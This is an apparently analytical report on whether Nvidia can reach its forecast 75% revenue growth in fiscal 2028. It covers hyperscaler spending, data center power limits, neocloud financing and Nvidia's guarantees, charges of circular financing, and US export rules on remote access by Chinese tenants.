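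| | Fiscal 2027 | Fiscal 2028, third-quarter mix | Fiscal 2028, even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers | $217 billion | $385 billion (up 78%) | $345 billion (up 59%) |
| AI clouds, industry and enterprise | $177 billion | $304 billion (up 72%) | $345 billion (up 94%) |
| Share of TrendForce's capital expenditure total that hyperscalers pay Nvidia | 23% | 25% | 23% |

With an even split, hyperscalers could spend the same share of their budgets on Nvidia's products as they do now. With the third-quarter mix, the share would have to rise by between two and three percentage points. (The percentages are rough, because TrendForce's total includes Chinese companies that Nvidia's forecast leaves out, and Nvidia may define a hyperscaler differently.)

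A rise of that size looks achievable. By Huang's figures for site costs, about 67% of the price of a Vera Rubin site goes to Nvidia, compared with 56% for a Grace Blackwell site. If hyperscalers switched from Grace Blackwell to Vera Rubin and changed nothing else, Nvidia's share of their capital expenditure could rise from 23% to about 27%. Faster growth in hyperscalers' use of their own chips would offset some of that increase.

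The calculation is weaker for customers other than the hyperscalers. If they kept buying at their third-quarter rate throughout fiscal 2028, they would spend $190 billion, and hyperscalers would have to spend almost $500 billion for Nvidia to meet its forecast. That would be a third of the $1.5 trillion, which seems too large a share given how much of the hyperscalers' budgets goes to buildings and other chips.

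### How concentrated the customers are

Over the first three quarters of fiscal 2027, four direct customers each accounted for 11% to 13% of Nvidia's revenue, and together for about half. EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* (2026) reports that three direct customers accounted for 16%, 15% and 13% over the first two quarters, and that Nvidia did not identify the largest.

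A direct customer is the company Nvidia bills, often an assembler. A cloud company may choose the equipment, negotiate the order and use the finished racks without being listed as a direct customer. It may also buy through several assemblers, and one assembler may build racks for several cloud companies.

The change between the two periods suggests that at least one of the large buyers is an assembler. The customer with 16% of first-half revenue bought about $28 billion of products in that half. For its share of nine-month revenue to be 13% or less, it can't have made up more than about 10% of third-quarter revenue. Such a cut would be odd for a hyperscaler in a quarter when hyperscalers as a group bought 23% more. More likely, Nvidia's customers gave some of the new Vera Rubin work to other assemblers.

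Losing an assembler would delay Nvidia's sales more than it would reduce them, because another assembler could build the same racks. Losing a final user would be worse, and it is hard to tell from Nvidia's list of direct customers how much each final user buys. If five hyperscalers shared the $385 billion equally, each would buy $77 billion. If one cut its purchases by 20%, Nvidia would lose about $15 billion, or nearly four percentage points of growth, unless other customers bought the systems.

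### Whether the sites will be ready

Nvidia expects Vera Rubin to bring in $40 billion of revenue per gigawatt. At that rate, the forecast requires about 17 gigawatts of data center capacity to be ready for Nvidia's equipment in fiscal 2028. If the customer mix is the same as in the third quarter, hyperscalers would need 9.6 gigawatts and other customers 7.6.

The amount Nvidia needs from hyperscalers is large but plausible. Amazon said in October 2025 that it had added more than 3.8 gigawatts of power capacity in twelve months and expected to double its total by the end of 2027, though some of that capacity powers Amazon's own chips. For the other group, the best comparison is Kress's estimate that neoclouds will add about 5 gigawatts in 2026. If they added the same amount in fiscal 2028 and filled it with Vera Rubin systems, Nvidia would receive $200 billion, about two-thirds of the $304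 billion it needs from the group. The rest would have to come from governments, businesses and faster construction by neoclouds.

Some customers can also avoid the wait for a grid connection by replacing old equipment in buildings that already have power. But Vera Rubin racks need liquid cooling and far more power than racks of older servers, so many of those buildings would first need new pipes and electrical equipment.

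Electricity supply is tight for most of fiscal 2028. PJM, which runs the grid for all or part of 13 US states, including the country's largest cluster of data centers in northern Virginia, pays power plants in advance to be available. Its December 2025 auction, which covered June 2027 to May 2028, ended 6.6 gigawatts short of the amount PJM wanted for reliability. Data centers can still connect, but the shortfall gives utilities a reason to delay new ones or require them to use less power at peak times.

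Many customers are instead generating power on site, usually with gas, but they have to wait for that equipment too. GE Vernova, one of the main makers of large gas turbines, said in December 2025 that its orders and reservations stretched into 2029. Smaller engines and fuel cells are quicker to get but usually cost more to run.

Construction delays have already forced customers to change their spending plans. In November 2025 CoreWeave cut its planned 2025 capital expenditure from at least $20 billion to between $12 billion and $14 billion, mainly because a developer was late delivering a data center. CoreWeave moved the spending into 2026 rather than canceling it.

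When data centers are finished late, Nvidia's revenue does not always fall immediately. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in the autumn of 2025 that Microsoft's main problem was a shortage of power and finished buildings, and that it could end up with chips it had nowhere to plug in. Nvidia would already have been paid for those chips, but it would lose revenue later, when the customer used up its stock before ordering more. Nvidia now says it gives priority to customers with finished sites, which should keep such stocks small.

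Local opposition to data centers probably threatens Nvidia's revenue in later years more than in fiscal 2028. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks protests against data centers, counted $98 billion of American projects that opponents blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. But opponents have the best chance of stopping a project before it has its permits. Most sites that will receive racks in 2027 should have passed that stage, because customers now arrange land and power two or three years ahead. A project that loses its permit this winter would mostly have brought Nvidia revenue in fiscal 2029 or later.

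Nvidia is trying to shorten data center construction. Its November release announced DSX POD, a design for complete Vera Rubin data centers that partners build and test inside modular containers before delivery. The containers reduce work on site but don't speed up grid connections. Nvidia also announced work with Australian data center companies on a planned buildout of up to 2 gigawatts by 2027. If all of that opened on time, it would provide more than a tenth of the capacity Nvidia needs for fiscal 2028, but the buildout is only planned, and 2 gigawatts is its maximum size.

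### Whether AI companies earn enough

Users of AI ultimately have to pay for these data centers. A one-gigawatt site costs its owner very roughly $10 billion a year. That consists of $8 billion if the $40 billion of Nvidia equipment lasts five years, $1.3 billion if the other $20 billion of assets lasts 15 years, and about $600 million for electricity at $70 per megawatt-hour. This estimate excludes staff, interest and profit. For the 17 gigawatts Nvidia expects to equip in fiscal 2028, the total is about $170 billion a year, on top of the cost of everything already installed.

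In the spring of 2026, AI companies' revenue was well below what they would need to cover the cost of the new sites, but it was growing very quickly. OpenAI's annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) passed $20 billion in 2025. Anthropic's rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion by April 2026. If these two companies were the only users of the new sites, their combined $50 billion would have to more than triple to cover the cost. That is possible by 2028, since Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in about four months, but Anthropic could not keep up that pace for long.

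Meta runs AI models to choose posts and advertisements, and has to recover the cost through advertising. Microsoft and Google sell AI as part of office software and search. These uses can pay for a lot of computing, but the companies rarely report how much revenue AI adds, so it is hard to tell whether that revenue covers the cost yet. Blackwood notes that Nvidia does not report sales for training and inference separately either. Separate figures would help, because customers' fees usually pay for inference, while AI companies often pay for training with investors' money.

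The cloud companies have a $2.5 trillion backlog of signed contracts, which, if paid in full, would cover more than a year and a half of spending at the rate TrendForce forecasts for 2027. But a few AI companies account for much of it. Microsoft said in January 2026 that OpenAI made up about 45% of its $625 billion backlog. OpenAI can honor contracts of that size only if its revenue keeps growing fast or investors keep funding it. The backlog therefore depends partly on the same assumption that AI companies will keep growing.

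### Why spending may hold

The best argument for continued spending came from Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, who said in February 2026 that Amazon was earning money from AI capacity as fast as it could install it. If that is still true, a cloud company that cuts its spending will have to turn away paying customers, who can go to a rival. The rise in GPU rental prices during 2026 suggests it is still true, at least for now.

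TrendForce's higher forecast for 2027 also supports Nvidia's, as does the money already spent on sites. A company with an empty building and a power contract loses money every month until it installs computers. But this support is limited, because the building and its other equipment are only about a third of the cost of a Vera Rubin site. The company still has to decide whether to spend the other two-thirds with Nvidia, and it could choose a cheaper chip or fill the building more slowly.

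### Why it may slow

Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against the US housing market before 2008, argues that large technology companies overstate their profits by overestimating how long their AI equipment will last. In November 2025 he estimated they would understate depreciation, the yearly cost of equipment wearing out or becoming obsolete, by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. If he is right, their spending on this equipment is less profitable than it looks, and shareholders may demand that they cut it once the full cost becomes clear.

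Some customers have renewed GPU contracts at double the price, which so far is evidence against Burry's argument, but those renewals reflect a shortage of new chips. If Nvidia and its suppliers deliver everything in the fiscal 2028 forecast, the shortage could ease, and his argument would strengthen just as customers decide what to order for the following year.

Cash is a more immediate constraint. S&P Global Ratings expects the six companies it follows to have negative free operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027, and not to recover until 2029, Sina reports. Their capital expenditure would exceed the cash their businesses bring in, so they would have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings. S&P still expects their spending to rise in 2027. But companies that once paid for data centers out of profits now need investors to agree, and investors can change their minds before a data center is finished.

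Even a moderate slowdown would matter. If TrendForce's nine companies raised their spending by 30% in 2027 instead of 60%, and Nvidia still received a quarter of it, hyperscalers would buy about $73 billion less from Nvidia than with the third-quarter mix. Nvidia's growth would fall from 75% to about 58%, unless other customers bought the unsold systems. Some probably would while supply was short, but many would have to borrow to do so.

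## Whether customers can finance their purchases

Hyperscalers pay for most of their Nvidia systems with their own cash or cheap debt. Neoclouds and AI labs depend much more on outside lenders and investors, and many need Nvidia's help to persuade those lenders. While systems are scarce, Nvidia could probably be stricter with these customers and still reach its forecast. That would be much harder if lenders lost confidence in these customers, and in October some investors were already demanding very high returns.

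### How a neocloud borrows to buy GPUs

A neocloud usually starts by signing a customer to a multiyear contract. It then sets up a separate company to own the GPUs and collect the customer's payments, so that a lender can seize both if the loan isn't repaid. The lender covers most of the cost, often around three-quarters, in stages as systems arrive. The neocloud's shareholders provide the rest. The customer's payments go first to running costs and loan payments, and the neocloud keeps what is left.

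GPUs lose value quickly, so lenders rely mainly on the rental contract. If Microsoft has promised to pay for five years, the loan is almost as safe as a loan to Microsoft. A neocloud that rents to hundreds of small companies may charge more, but it can't offer a lender that kind of promise. Nvidia addresses this with a "take-or-pay" commitment, which Kress described on the *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). Nvidia agrees to pay for part of a site's capacity whether or not anyone uses it, and in return gets a share of the rent above that minimum.

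Suppose a neocloud buys $4 billion of Vera Rubin systems, enough for a 100-megawatt site, with $1 billion of its own money and a five-year loan of $3 billion at 10% interest. It owes the lender $791 million a year and spends another $400 million a year on the building, power and staff. Nvidia guarantees the neocloud $1.2 billion of revenue a year, just enough to cover these costs, in exchange for a quarter of any revenue above that. These terms are invented, but Kress described this structure.

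| Yearly rent from customers | Nvidia pays | Nvidia receives | Left for the neocloud | Left without Nvidia's commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.0 billion | Nothing | $200 million | $609 million | $809 million |
| $1.5 billion | Nothing | $75 million | $234 million | $309 million |
| $0.9 billion | $300 million | Nothing | $9 million | Shortfall of $291 million |

In the last row, the neocloud would default without Nvidia's payment. Nvidia can afford it, since five years of such payments would cost $1.5 billion and Nvidia makes about $2.9 billion of gross profit on the equipment at a 72.5% margin. If nobody rented the site, Nvidia would owe $6 billion over the five years, more than the neocloud paid for the equipment. But Nvidia could use the GPUs itself or find other customers for them.

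Nvidia made a similar promise to CoreWeave in September 2025. Until April 2032, it has to buy capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to other customers. The order had an initial value of $6.3 billion, which averages a little under $1 billion a year.

With a guarantee, Nvidia promises a landlord or lender that it will pay if the neocloud does not, but it doesn't rent anything itself. In the quarter ending in October 2025, Nvidia guaranteed $860 million of one partner's lease payments. The partner put $470 million into escrow, which left Nvidia with at most $390 million at risk.

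Nvidia also buys shares in neoclouds. The money helps them cover the part of a project's cost that lenders typically won't finance, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026). Nvidia can therefore provide both some of the down payment on its own GPUs and the promise that secures the loan.

### What Nvidia had promised by 25 October

A year after that $860 million lease guarantee, Nvidia had guaranteed up to $118 billion, including up to $105 billion for construction connected with OpenAI, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). The lack of payments offers limited reassurance, because the guarantees take effect gradually as construction advances, and few projects can have reached the stage where anyone could make a claim.

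Nvidia had also committed $102 billion to cloud services and data center leases, up from $74 billion in July. Kress wrote in August that this capacity is for Nvidia's own research, such as testing chips and developing open models, according to Jon Peddie Research. The leases last up to 20 years, and some won't start until fiscal 2033. Much of the $102 billion is therefore probably ordinary spending on computing that Nvidia needs. But a neocloud can borrow against a contract with Nvidia regardless of how Nvidia uses the computers, so some of this spending also helps customers buy GPUs. It is unclear how much of the spending is take-or-pay.

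Press totals for all of Nvidia's commitments vary because they cover different dates and different items. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* appeared on 16 November, the day before the third-quarter results, so its total must rest on earlier figures. Most of the $530 billion is supply commitments, so the term "financial guarantees" in the headline is wrong. Shilov's total of $540 billion, published after the results, is only $10 billion higher. Supply commitments alone had risen by $111 billion since July, so the two totals can't cover the same items.

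Other totals based on the July figures also differ. Vivek Arya of Bank of America got about $500 billion from the finance chief's August commentary. Tunguz (2026), a venture capitalist, got $581 billion, but $101 billion of that was shares Nvidia owned or had agreed to buy. Nvidia's supply commitments, guarantees, and cloud and lease commitments as of 25 October total $610 billion, of which $390 billion is for supply. None of these totals is an estimate of Nvidia's losses, because the company expects to sell the parts, use much of the computing capacity, and pay little or nothing under the guarantees.

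### The OpenAI site in Ohio

The $105 billion guarantee is for PORTS-Pike, a data center campus in southern Ohio. SB Energy, a developer backed by Japan's SoftBank, is building the campus. OpenAI will use the first 4.25 gigawatts. OpenAI has promised to install only Nvidia equipment there, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026).

Nvidia is guaranteeing the value of the data centers, not OpenAI's rent, as Dina (2026) explains in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*. Under such a guarantee, the guarantor usually makes up the difference if the property is worth less than an agreed amount when the tenant leaves. If OpenAI left and the buildings were worth $30 billion less than that amount, Nvidia would owe $30 billion, but not the rent OpenAI had stopped paying.

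The maximum guarantee is almost $25 billion per gigawatt. Huang estimates that everything in a data center apart from Nvidia's equipment costs about $20 billion per gigawatt, so the guarantee seems large enough to cover the full cost of the buildings, with some left over for interest or power plants. Patrizio (2026) reports in *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* that Nvidia had considered guaranteeing as much as $250 billion. Technopolis News cites reports that Kress cut the amount.

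OpenAI or its backers still have to find $150 billion to $200 billion for each generation of equipment, because the guarantee does not pay for any GPUs. Some of that money could come from the financing platforms that Nvidia announced in August with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR. The platforms are meant to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for AI labs' infrastructure.

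The Ohio guarantee hardly matters for the fiscal 2028 forecast, because the site won't open before fiscal 2029. The remaining guarantees, about $13 billion, could support sales in the forecast year. If they all covered buildings, those buildings would hold about $26 billion of Nvidia equipment based on Huang's figures, or 3.5% of forecast revenue. Take-or-pay commitments and direct support for AI labs are likely to matter more.

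### The conditions Nvidia set out in November

Nvidia said in November that its commitments take effect only after the customer has secured financing and the capacity is deployed, operating and accepted. Technopolis News reports a slightly looser test for Ohio, where financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment must be under way. If a project stalls before meeting its conditions, Nvidia owes nothing. Kress called this a clarification of existing terms, although Nvidia had not made the Ohio conditions public before.

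The parties can sign the loan and Nvidia's promise at the same time, with the promise taking effect later. This satisfies both the lender, which wants the promise before it lends, and Nvidia, which wants the loan in place before its promise takes effect. The lender then knows it will have Nvidia's backing once the site is operating, but it has to bear the construction risk itself or find someone else who will.

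In the example above, the neocloud owes its lender about $66 million a month. If its GPUs arrived in December 2027 but the building was not ready until March, it would owe nearly $200 million before it earned any rent. Nvidia's minimum would not yet apply, though Nvidia would probably have booked the sale already. The November conditions protect Nvidia well, but they make its commitments worth less to a cautious lender.

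### Whether stricter terms would cost Nvidia sales

Kress also said Nvidia would be "disciplined and selective" about whom it supports. She told analysts that Nvidia was taking "a very strong look" at which companies to help finance, Technopolis News reports. This seems to mean that Nvidia will still back companies, but fewer of them and with firmer plans. *‘I don’t even need you guys’* (Dina, 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that Nvidia had begun to pull back while Huang was still in charge, so the policy may well outlast Kress's time as interim chief executive.

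Nvidia's partners had already complained about its terms in the summer. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* covers a report that Nvidia had told cloud companies they could rent out its GPUs only to customers it approved. This restriction would protect Nvidia from weak tenants, but it would also limit the freedom that a take-or-pay commitment is supposed to give the neocloud.

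Tunguz (2026), in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, argues that tighter financing is already changing whom Nvidia sells to. Customers other than hyperscalers accounted for 45.3% of data center revenue in the second quarter and 44.1% in the third, and Tunguz points out that hyperscalers, unlike neoclouds, are designing chips to replace Nvidia's. Greater reliance on hyperscalers is a reasonable long-term worry, but the drop is weak evidence that tighter financing is already causing it. Sales to the other customers still grew 18% in the third quarter, hyperscalers were buying the first Vera Rubin systems, and Nvidia set out its conditions only after the quarter had ended.

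Stricter terms should reduce Nvidia's revenue only slightly in early fiscal 2028, because other customers will still be waiting for systems. The risk is greater later in the year. For revenue to grow 75%, the final quarter has to bring in roughly $225 billion to $233 billion, and many of the sites for those systems will need loans during 2027. By then supply may be catching up with demand, leaving fewer customers waiting to replace those that drop out.

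Borrowing was already difficult in October. CoreWeave's bonds yielded more than 15%, Parekh reports, and shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, another neocloud, fell by 15% to 20% in a week. Nebius took a 364-day loan from Citi because the market for risky corporate bonds was on hold until after the US midterm elections, according to Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026). Such a loan is meant to cover the borrower until it can sell longer-term debt. Nebius will have to repay or replace it around October 2027, when Nvidia will need its neocloud customers to buy more than ever.

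A higher interest rate would not by itself stop many purchases. At 15% interest instead of 10%, the example neocloud's yearly loan payments would rise from $791 million to $895 million, which it could afford at either of the two higher rent levels. It would have much more trouble if lenders covered only half the price of the equipment instead of three-quarters, because its shareholders would have to provide another $1 billion before the first GPU arrived.

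### The charge of circular financing

Critics say that Nvidia is partly funding its own demand. Credit investors have good reason to worry about this even if they think AI is useful. When Nvidia invests in a neocloud and promises to rent its spare capacity, the neocloud can raise a loan and spend most of it on GPUs. Nvidia can then report the sale as revenue even if no outside customer has committed to anything. The lender has mostly judged that Nvidia will pay, but the loan may be mistaken for a sign that the neocloud's business is sound.

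Nvidia is also likely to have to honor many of its commitments at once, because neoclouds rent out the same machines to similar customers and their rents would probably fall together. Nvidia would then owe the most just as its own sales and the resale value of its GPUs were falling. Because it is backing its own customers, it has very little of the protection that a bank gets from lending to a hundred unrelated businesses.

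Lucent, an American maker of telephone equipment, is the usual precedent. By 2000 it had promised about $8 billion of financing to its customers, roughly a quarter of a year's revenue. Many of those customers failed when the telecom boom ended, and Lucent lost the money and the sales. Nvidia's $118 billion of guarantees is 28% of its expected fiscal 2027 revenue, although most of the guarantees are for buildings in Ohio that haven't been built yet.

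Firmus, an Australian neocloud, is an example of why investors are uneasy. It tried and failed to sell shares to the public, after which Nvidia was in talks to support it, Dina (2026) reports in *Huang*. Huang had called neocloud demand "off the charts". That may be true, since a company can have plenty of customers and still owe too much, but investors declined to buy Firmus's shares on the terms offered. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* describes Nvidia as "something of a central bank" for these companies, although Nvidia, unlike a central bank, also sells products to the companies it supports.

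Kress raised the charge herself on the August call. She said that frontier labs had proven technology and fast-growing sales but lacked the long credit history that lenders want, and that Nvidia was filling this gap. She said Nvidia was not making loans and that "independent capital still underwrites every deal on its own merits". Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion in the labs, which she called a small fraction of its expected free cash flow over the same period. She also said that if a customer failed, Nvidia could move the GPUs to another one.

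*What happens if your neocloud fails?* (Kulp, 2026) quotes an expert who says that a failed neocloud's assets don't disappear but will probably be "repriced". In a shortage, a new owner might pay almost as much as the old one did. In a slump, the lender or Nvidia would take a loss, and cheap secondhand GPUs would compete with new ones.

Kress's point about independent capital is weaker. Lenders put up their own money, but some would not lend without Nvidia's commitments, which is why Nvidia offers them.

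Rising GPU rents and contract renewals are better evidence that, for now, people outside this circle want the computers. Nvidia could also afford large losses, since its third-quarter net income of $64.9 billion was more than half of its maximum exposure under the guarantees. The charge of circular financing therefore matters more for how long Nvidia's growth can last than for whether it will reach $741 billion in fiscal 2028. Supporting customers makes that figure easier to reach, and any resulting losses would come mostly in later years.

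### How much revenue depends on Nvidia's support

Kress estimated in August that labs backed by Nvidia's balance sheet would provide about a quarter of its business, which would be about $185 billion of the forecast $741 billion. But the estimate covers all of those labs' demand, including purchases they could finance alone. She said one unnamed lab would get credit support for nearly 2 gigawatts in addition to "substantial" capacity it had secured without Nvidia's help.

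Kress's estimate also leaves out neoclouds that serve other customers. She said the remaining three-quarters of the business would come from companies that have investment-grade credit ratings or are backed by a company that does. Nvidia has such a rating, so a neocloud with a take-or-pay commitment from Nvidia could fall into this supposedly safer group.

| What counts as dependent | Fiscal 2028 revenue | Share of $741 billion |
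|---|---|---|
| Only the nearly 2 gigawatts for the unnamed lab | About $80 billion | 11% |
| All demand from the labs Nvidia supports | $185 billion | 25% |
| Those labs plus a quarter of neocloud purchases | $235 billion | 32% |

The first row assumes that Nvidia delivers all of the lab's equipment within the year. The last row uses the earlier figure of $200 billion for 5 gigawatts of neocloud capacity and assumes that a quarter of it needs Nvidia's backing. That row probably counts some sales twice, because labs rent from neoclouds. About a quarter seems the most reasonable estimate.

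Labs account for a larger share of the forecast growth than of the total. Kress expects frontier labs to provide 15% of data center revenue in fiscal 2027, or about $59 billion. If the labs that Nvidia supports buy $185 billion of equipment in fiscal 2028, the $126 billion increase would be about 40% of the growth Nvidia forecasts. This figure is rough because Kress's two estimates may define the labs differently, but it suggests that Nvidia is relying on its least creditworthy large customers to increase their purchases fastest.

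Little of this revenue would disappear if Nvidia merely became more selective. If a tenth of the $185 billion fell through and nobody else bought the systems, growth would drop from 75% to about 71%. If a third fell through, growth would drop to 60%. A loss that large would probably happen only if lenders pulled back too.

### Signs of trouble

Neocloud bond yields give the earliest warning of financing trouble because they change daily. In October, buyers demanded a 15% yield on CoreWeave's bonds, which are loans to the company as a whole. Loans secured on GPUs and a good customer contract normally carry lower interest rates. New bond sales should show whether investors were only waiting for the elections, which are now over. If yields stay above 15% in early 2027 and neoclouds keep taking loans of a year or less, many of them may be unable to finance the sites they plan to open late that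 year.

Nvidia could report no payments under its guarantees for several more quarters even if its partners were struggling, because a customer has to default first and most of the guarantees have yet to take effect. Nvidia would normally have to record a liability for losses it considers probable before it paid them, so such a charge would be an earlier sign of trouble. Another would be a new guarantee for a partner that had just failed to raise money elsewhere.

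If customers are slow to pay Nvidia, its receivables, the bills they have not yet paid, will rise. In the July quarter, receivables rose to $63 billion and the average collection time rose from 45 to 60 days, according to Tunguz. Kress attributed the increase to longer payment terms for certain investment-grade customers making large purchases over several quarters. If that is right, the bills weren't overdue, but Nvidia was still giving customers more credit. If collection still takes 60 days, fourth-quarter revenue of $130 billion would leave Nvidia with about $80 billion of receivables at the end of January. A much higher figure would be worrying unless Nvidia had again agreed to longer terms.

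The delayed 10-Q should give more detail on all of this, but Nvidia had not filed it in the first week of December. According to footnoted*'s *Nvidia breaks its cycle…* (2026), the company planned in November to file "in the coming weeks" and posted supplementary financial information in the meantime. Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026) reports that on 4 December Nvidia notified regulators that it would miss the deadline, for the first time since 2006. The notice gives it five more days to file.

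Nvidia blamed weaknesses in its internal controls. Senior managers had not disclosed relationships covered by its conflict-of-interest policy, and staff had not passed on hotline reports, according to *Nvidia misses its 10-Q date and re-checks controlled chip shipments in Taiwan* (Second Order by TKN, 2026). Nvidia also withdrew its earlier conclusions that its controls were sound, along with its auditor's opinion on them. The withdrawal does not restate revenue, and the failures Nvidia described don't concern the guarantees. But outsiders can't see most of the contracts behind the $118 billion and the $102 billion, so they have to rely on Nvidia's controls to catch a deal that a manager had a personal reason to approve.

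## China, export controls and the change of leadership

Nvidia's forecast probably includes no sales of data center chips in China, so tighter US restrictions on China itself would have little effect on it. But a US rule that took effect on 19 November also restricts what data centers in other countries can do for Chinese customers, which could reduce sales Nvidia is counting on. Huang's brief departure matters less for fiscal 2028, because Nvidia had already designed the products and ordered much of the supply.

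### What the forecast leaves out

Nvidia's $130 billion guidance for the fourth quarter excludes data center compute revenue from China, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). In August Nvidia made the same exclusion for the third quarter. It doesn't seem to have said explicitly on either occasion that its fiscal 2028 forecast excludes this revenue, but the forecast very likely does. Nvidia would be unlikely to leave uncertain sales out of a three-month forecast but include them in one that looks fourteen months ahead.

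If the forecast assumes no revenue from China, Nvidia can reach $741 billion without any export licenses for sales there, and any license it gets could add to that. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports for the Commerce Department, began to consider some chip sales to China case by case under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The policy covers chips about as powerful as the H200, from the Hopper generation, but not Blackwell or Rubin chips. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a laboratory in the United States has to test samples first, and a maker's shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half of what it has shipped to American users.

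Before the restrictions of April 2025, Nvidia had expected to sell about $8 billion of H20 chips in one quarter. Sales at that rate for a year would add $32 billion to fiscal 2028 revenue, or between seven and eight percentage points of growth. The actual gain would probably be much smaller, because the Chinese government also has to let companies buy the chips, and in 2025 it discouraged them from buying the H20. Older chips need memory and packaging too, so some of these sales might replace sales of other chips.

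The exclusion covers only "compute", meaning processors and the systems built around them, so Nvidia may still be counting on selling networking equipment and gaming chips in China. In the quarter that ended in October 2025, it sold only about $50 million of H20s but reported roughly $3 billion of revenue from customers headquartered in China. If a Malaysian neocloud buys GPUs to rent to a Chinese company, Nvidia presumably treats that as a sale to Malaysia, which the forecast can include.

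### What the November rule restricts

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary, even outside China. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed this in guidance in May 2026, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). In 2009, however, BIS had concluded that export controls did not cover the sale of computing power over a network, the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent machines in Malaysia that exporters would have needed a license to sell to it.

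The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes most of that gap. It also adds a separate license requirement for five countries where the government thinks chips are especially likely to be diverted.

| | Chinese tenants | Five countries |
|---|---|---|
| What needs a license | Advanced chips for data centers that provide a significant amount of computing power to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent | Shipments of advanced chips |
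| Where | Data centers in any foreign country | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil |
| Main exemption | Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media | Buyers with an American headquarters or parent, if the exporter reports the sale |

The tenant restriction also applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo, but China matters most to Nvidia. A data center that already serves such tenants has 90 days from 19 November to get a license, until 17 February 2027, which is less than three weeks into fiscal 2028. The bureau is accepting comments until 19 January and could still change the rule.

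The limit for "significant" computing power is low, at 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation, added up over all the chips that Chinese customers can use. The limit equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips from 2022, or about 86 Rubin GPUs at the training speed Nvidia gives, which is little more than one Vera Rubin rack. Operators can't avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work among several connected sites, because the rule counts linked data centers together, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

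American cloud companies can still supply their own sites in Malaysia without the new country license, but they would need permission to equip those sites for a large Chinese tenant. An operator that takes on such a tenant after buying its chips also needs a license, even if Nvidia had no reason to expect this when it sold them.

Coverage such as CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) connected the rule with Huang's resignation. Officials may have timed the rule in response to the resignation, but they can't have written its 132 pages in the four days between the two announcements, and Wiley calls the rule "long-awaited". Nvidia probably expected a rule like this when it gave the 70% forecast in August.

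### How much revenue is exposed

Nvidia has not published an estimate of the rule's effect. According to 刘, Kress did not mention export controls among the factors that the 75% forecast took into account. Kress raised the forecast one day after the government released the rule. Her comment on 1 December that demand still exceeded supply despite the new controls is better evidence of the effect, because by then Nvidia had had two weeks to study the rule.

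Nvidia and Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company, reportedly made deals worth $12 billion, the closest available measure of one affected customer's business. The table compares losing that amount in fiscal 2028 with losing sales of half a gigawatt and a full gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, at Nvidia's figure of $40 billion per gigawatt.

| Sales blocked in fiscal 2028 | Growth if nobody else buys the systems | Growth if others buy three-quarters of them |
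|---|---|---|
| $12 billion | 72% | 74% |
| $20 billion (half a gigawatt) | 70% | 74% |
| $40 billion (one gigawatt) | 66% | 73% |

One gigawatt would be a fifth of what Kress expects the neoclouds to install in 2026, so the last row is probably close to the worst case. The bureau will also consider applications from data centers with Chinese tenants case by case, and may approve some.

The right-hand column depends on what limits Nvidia's sales. If the limit is the supply of chips, as Hsiao accepted in August, another customer will buy whatever a Malaysian data center can't. If it is the supply of finished data centers with power, blocking a site in Malaysia leaves one fewer place to install GPUs. Chips are probably still the tighter limit this winter, but that could change by the end of fiscal 2028, when Nvidia needs its largest quarterly sales.

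Slow licensing could reduce fiscal 2028 revenue almost as much as refusals. The United States announced plans for large chip sales to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in May 2025, but the Commerce Department did not approve the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips to a company in each country until November. A similar six-month delay for systems due in August 2027 would push their revenue into fiscal 2029. The Commerce Secretary can also add countries to the list of five, and the bureau has threatened new license requirements for countries that tolerate evasion.

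### The risk that chips sold elsewhere reached China

Smuggling poses a different problem, because the sale looks legitimate when Nvidia makes it. Nvidia sells chips to an assembler, the assembler sells servers to a company in Southeast Asia, and someone then moves the servers to China. Nvidia usually books its revenue at the first step. Investigators may not find out for a year or more, so what they uncover in fiscal 2028 could well involve chips Nvidia sold in 2025 or 2026.

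Stopping the smuggling of AI chips into China would probably not reduce demand much. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in during 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The same number of Rubin GPUs at $55,000 each would cost $7.7 billion, or less than two percentage points of Nvidia's growth in fiscal 2028. Nvidia could probably sell most of those GPUs to other buyers.

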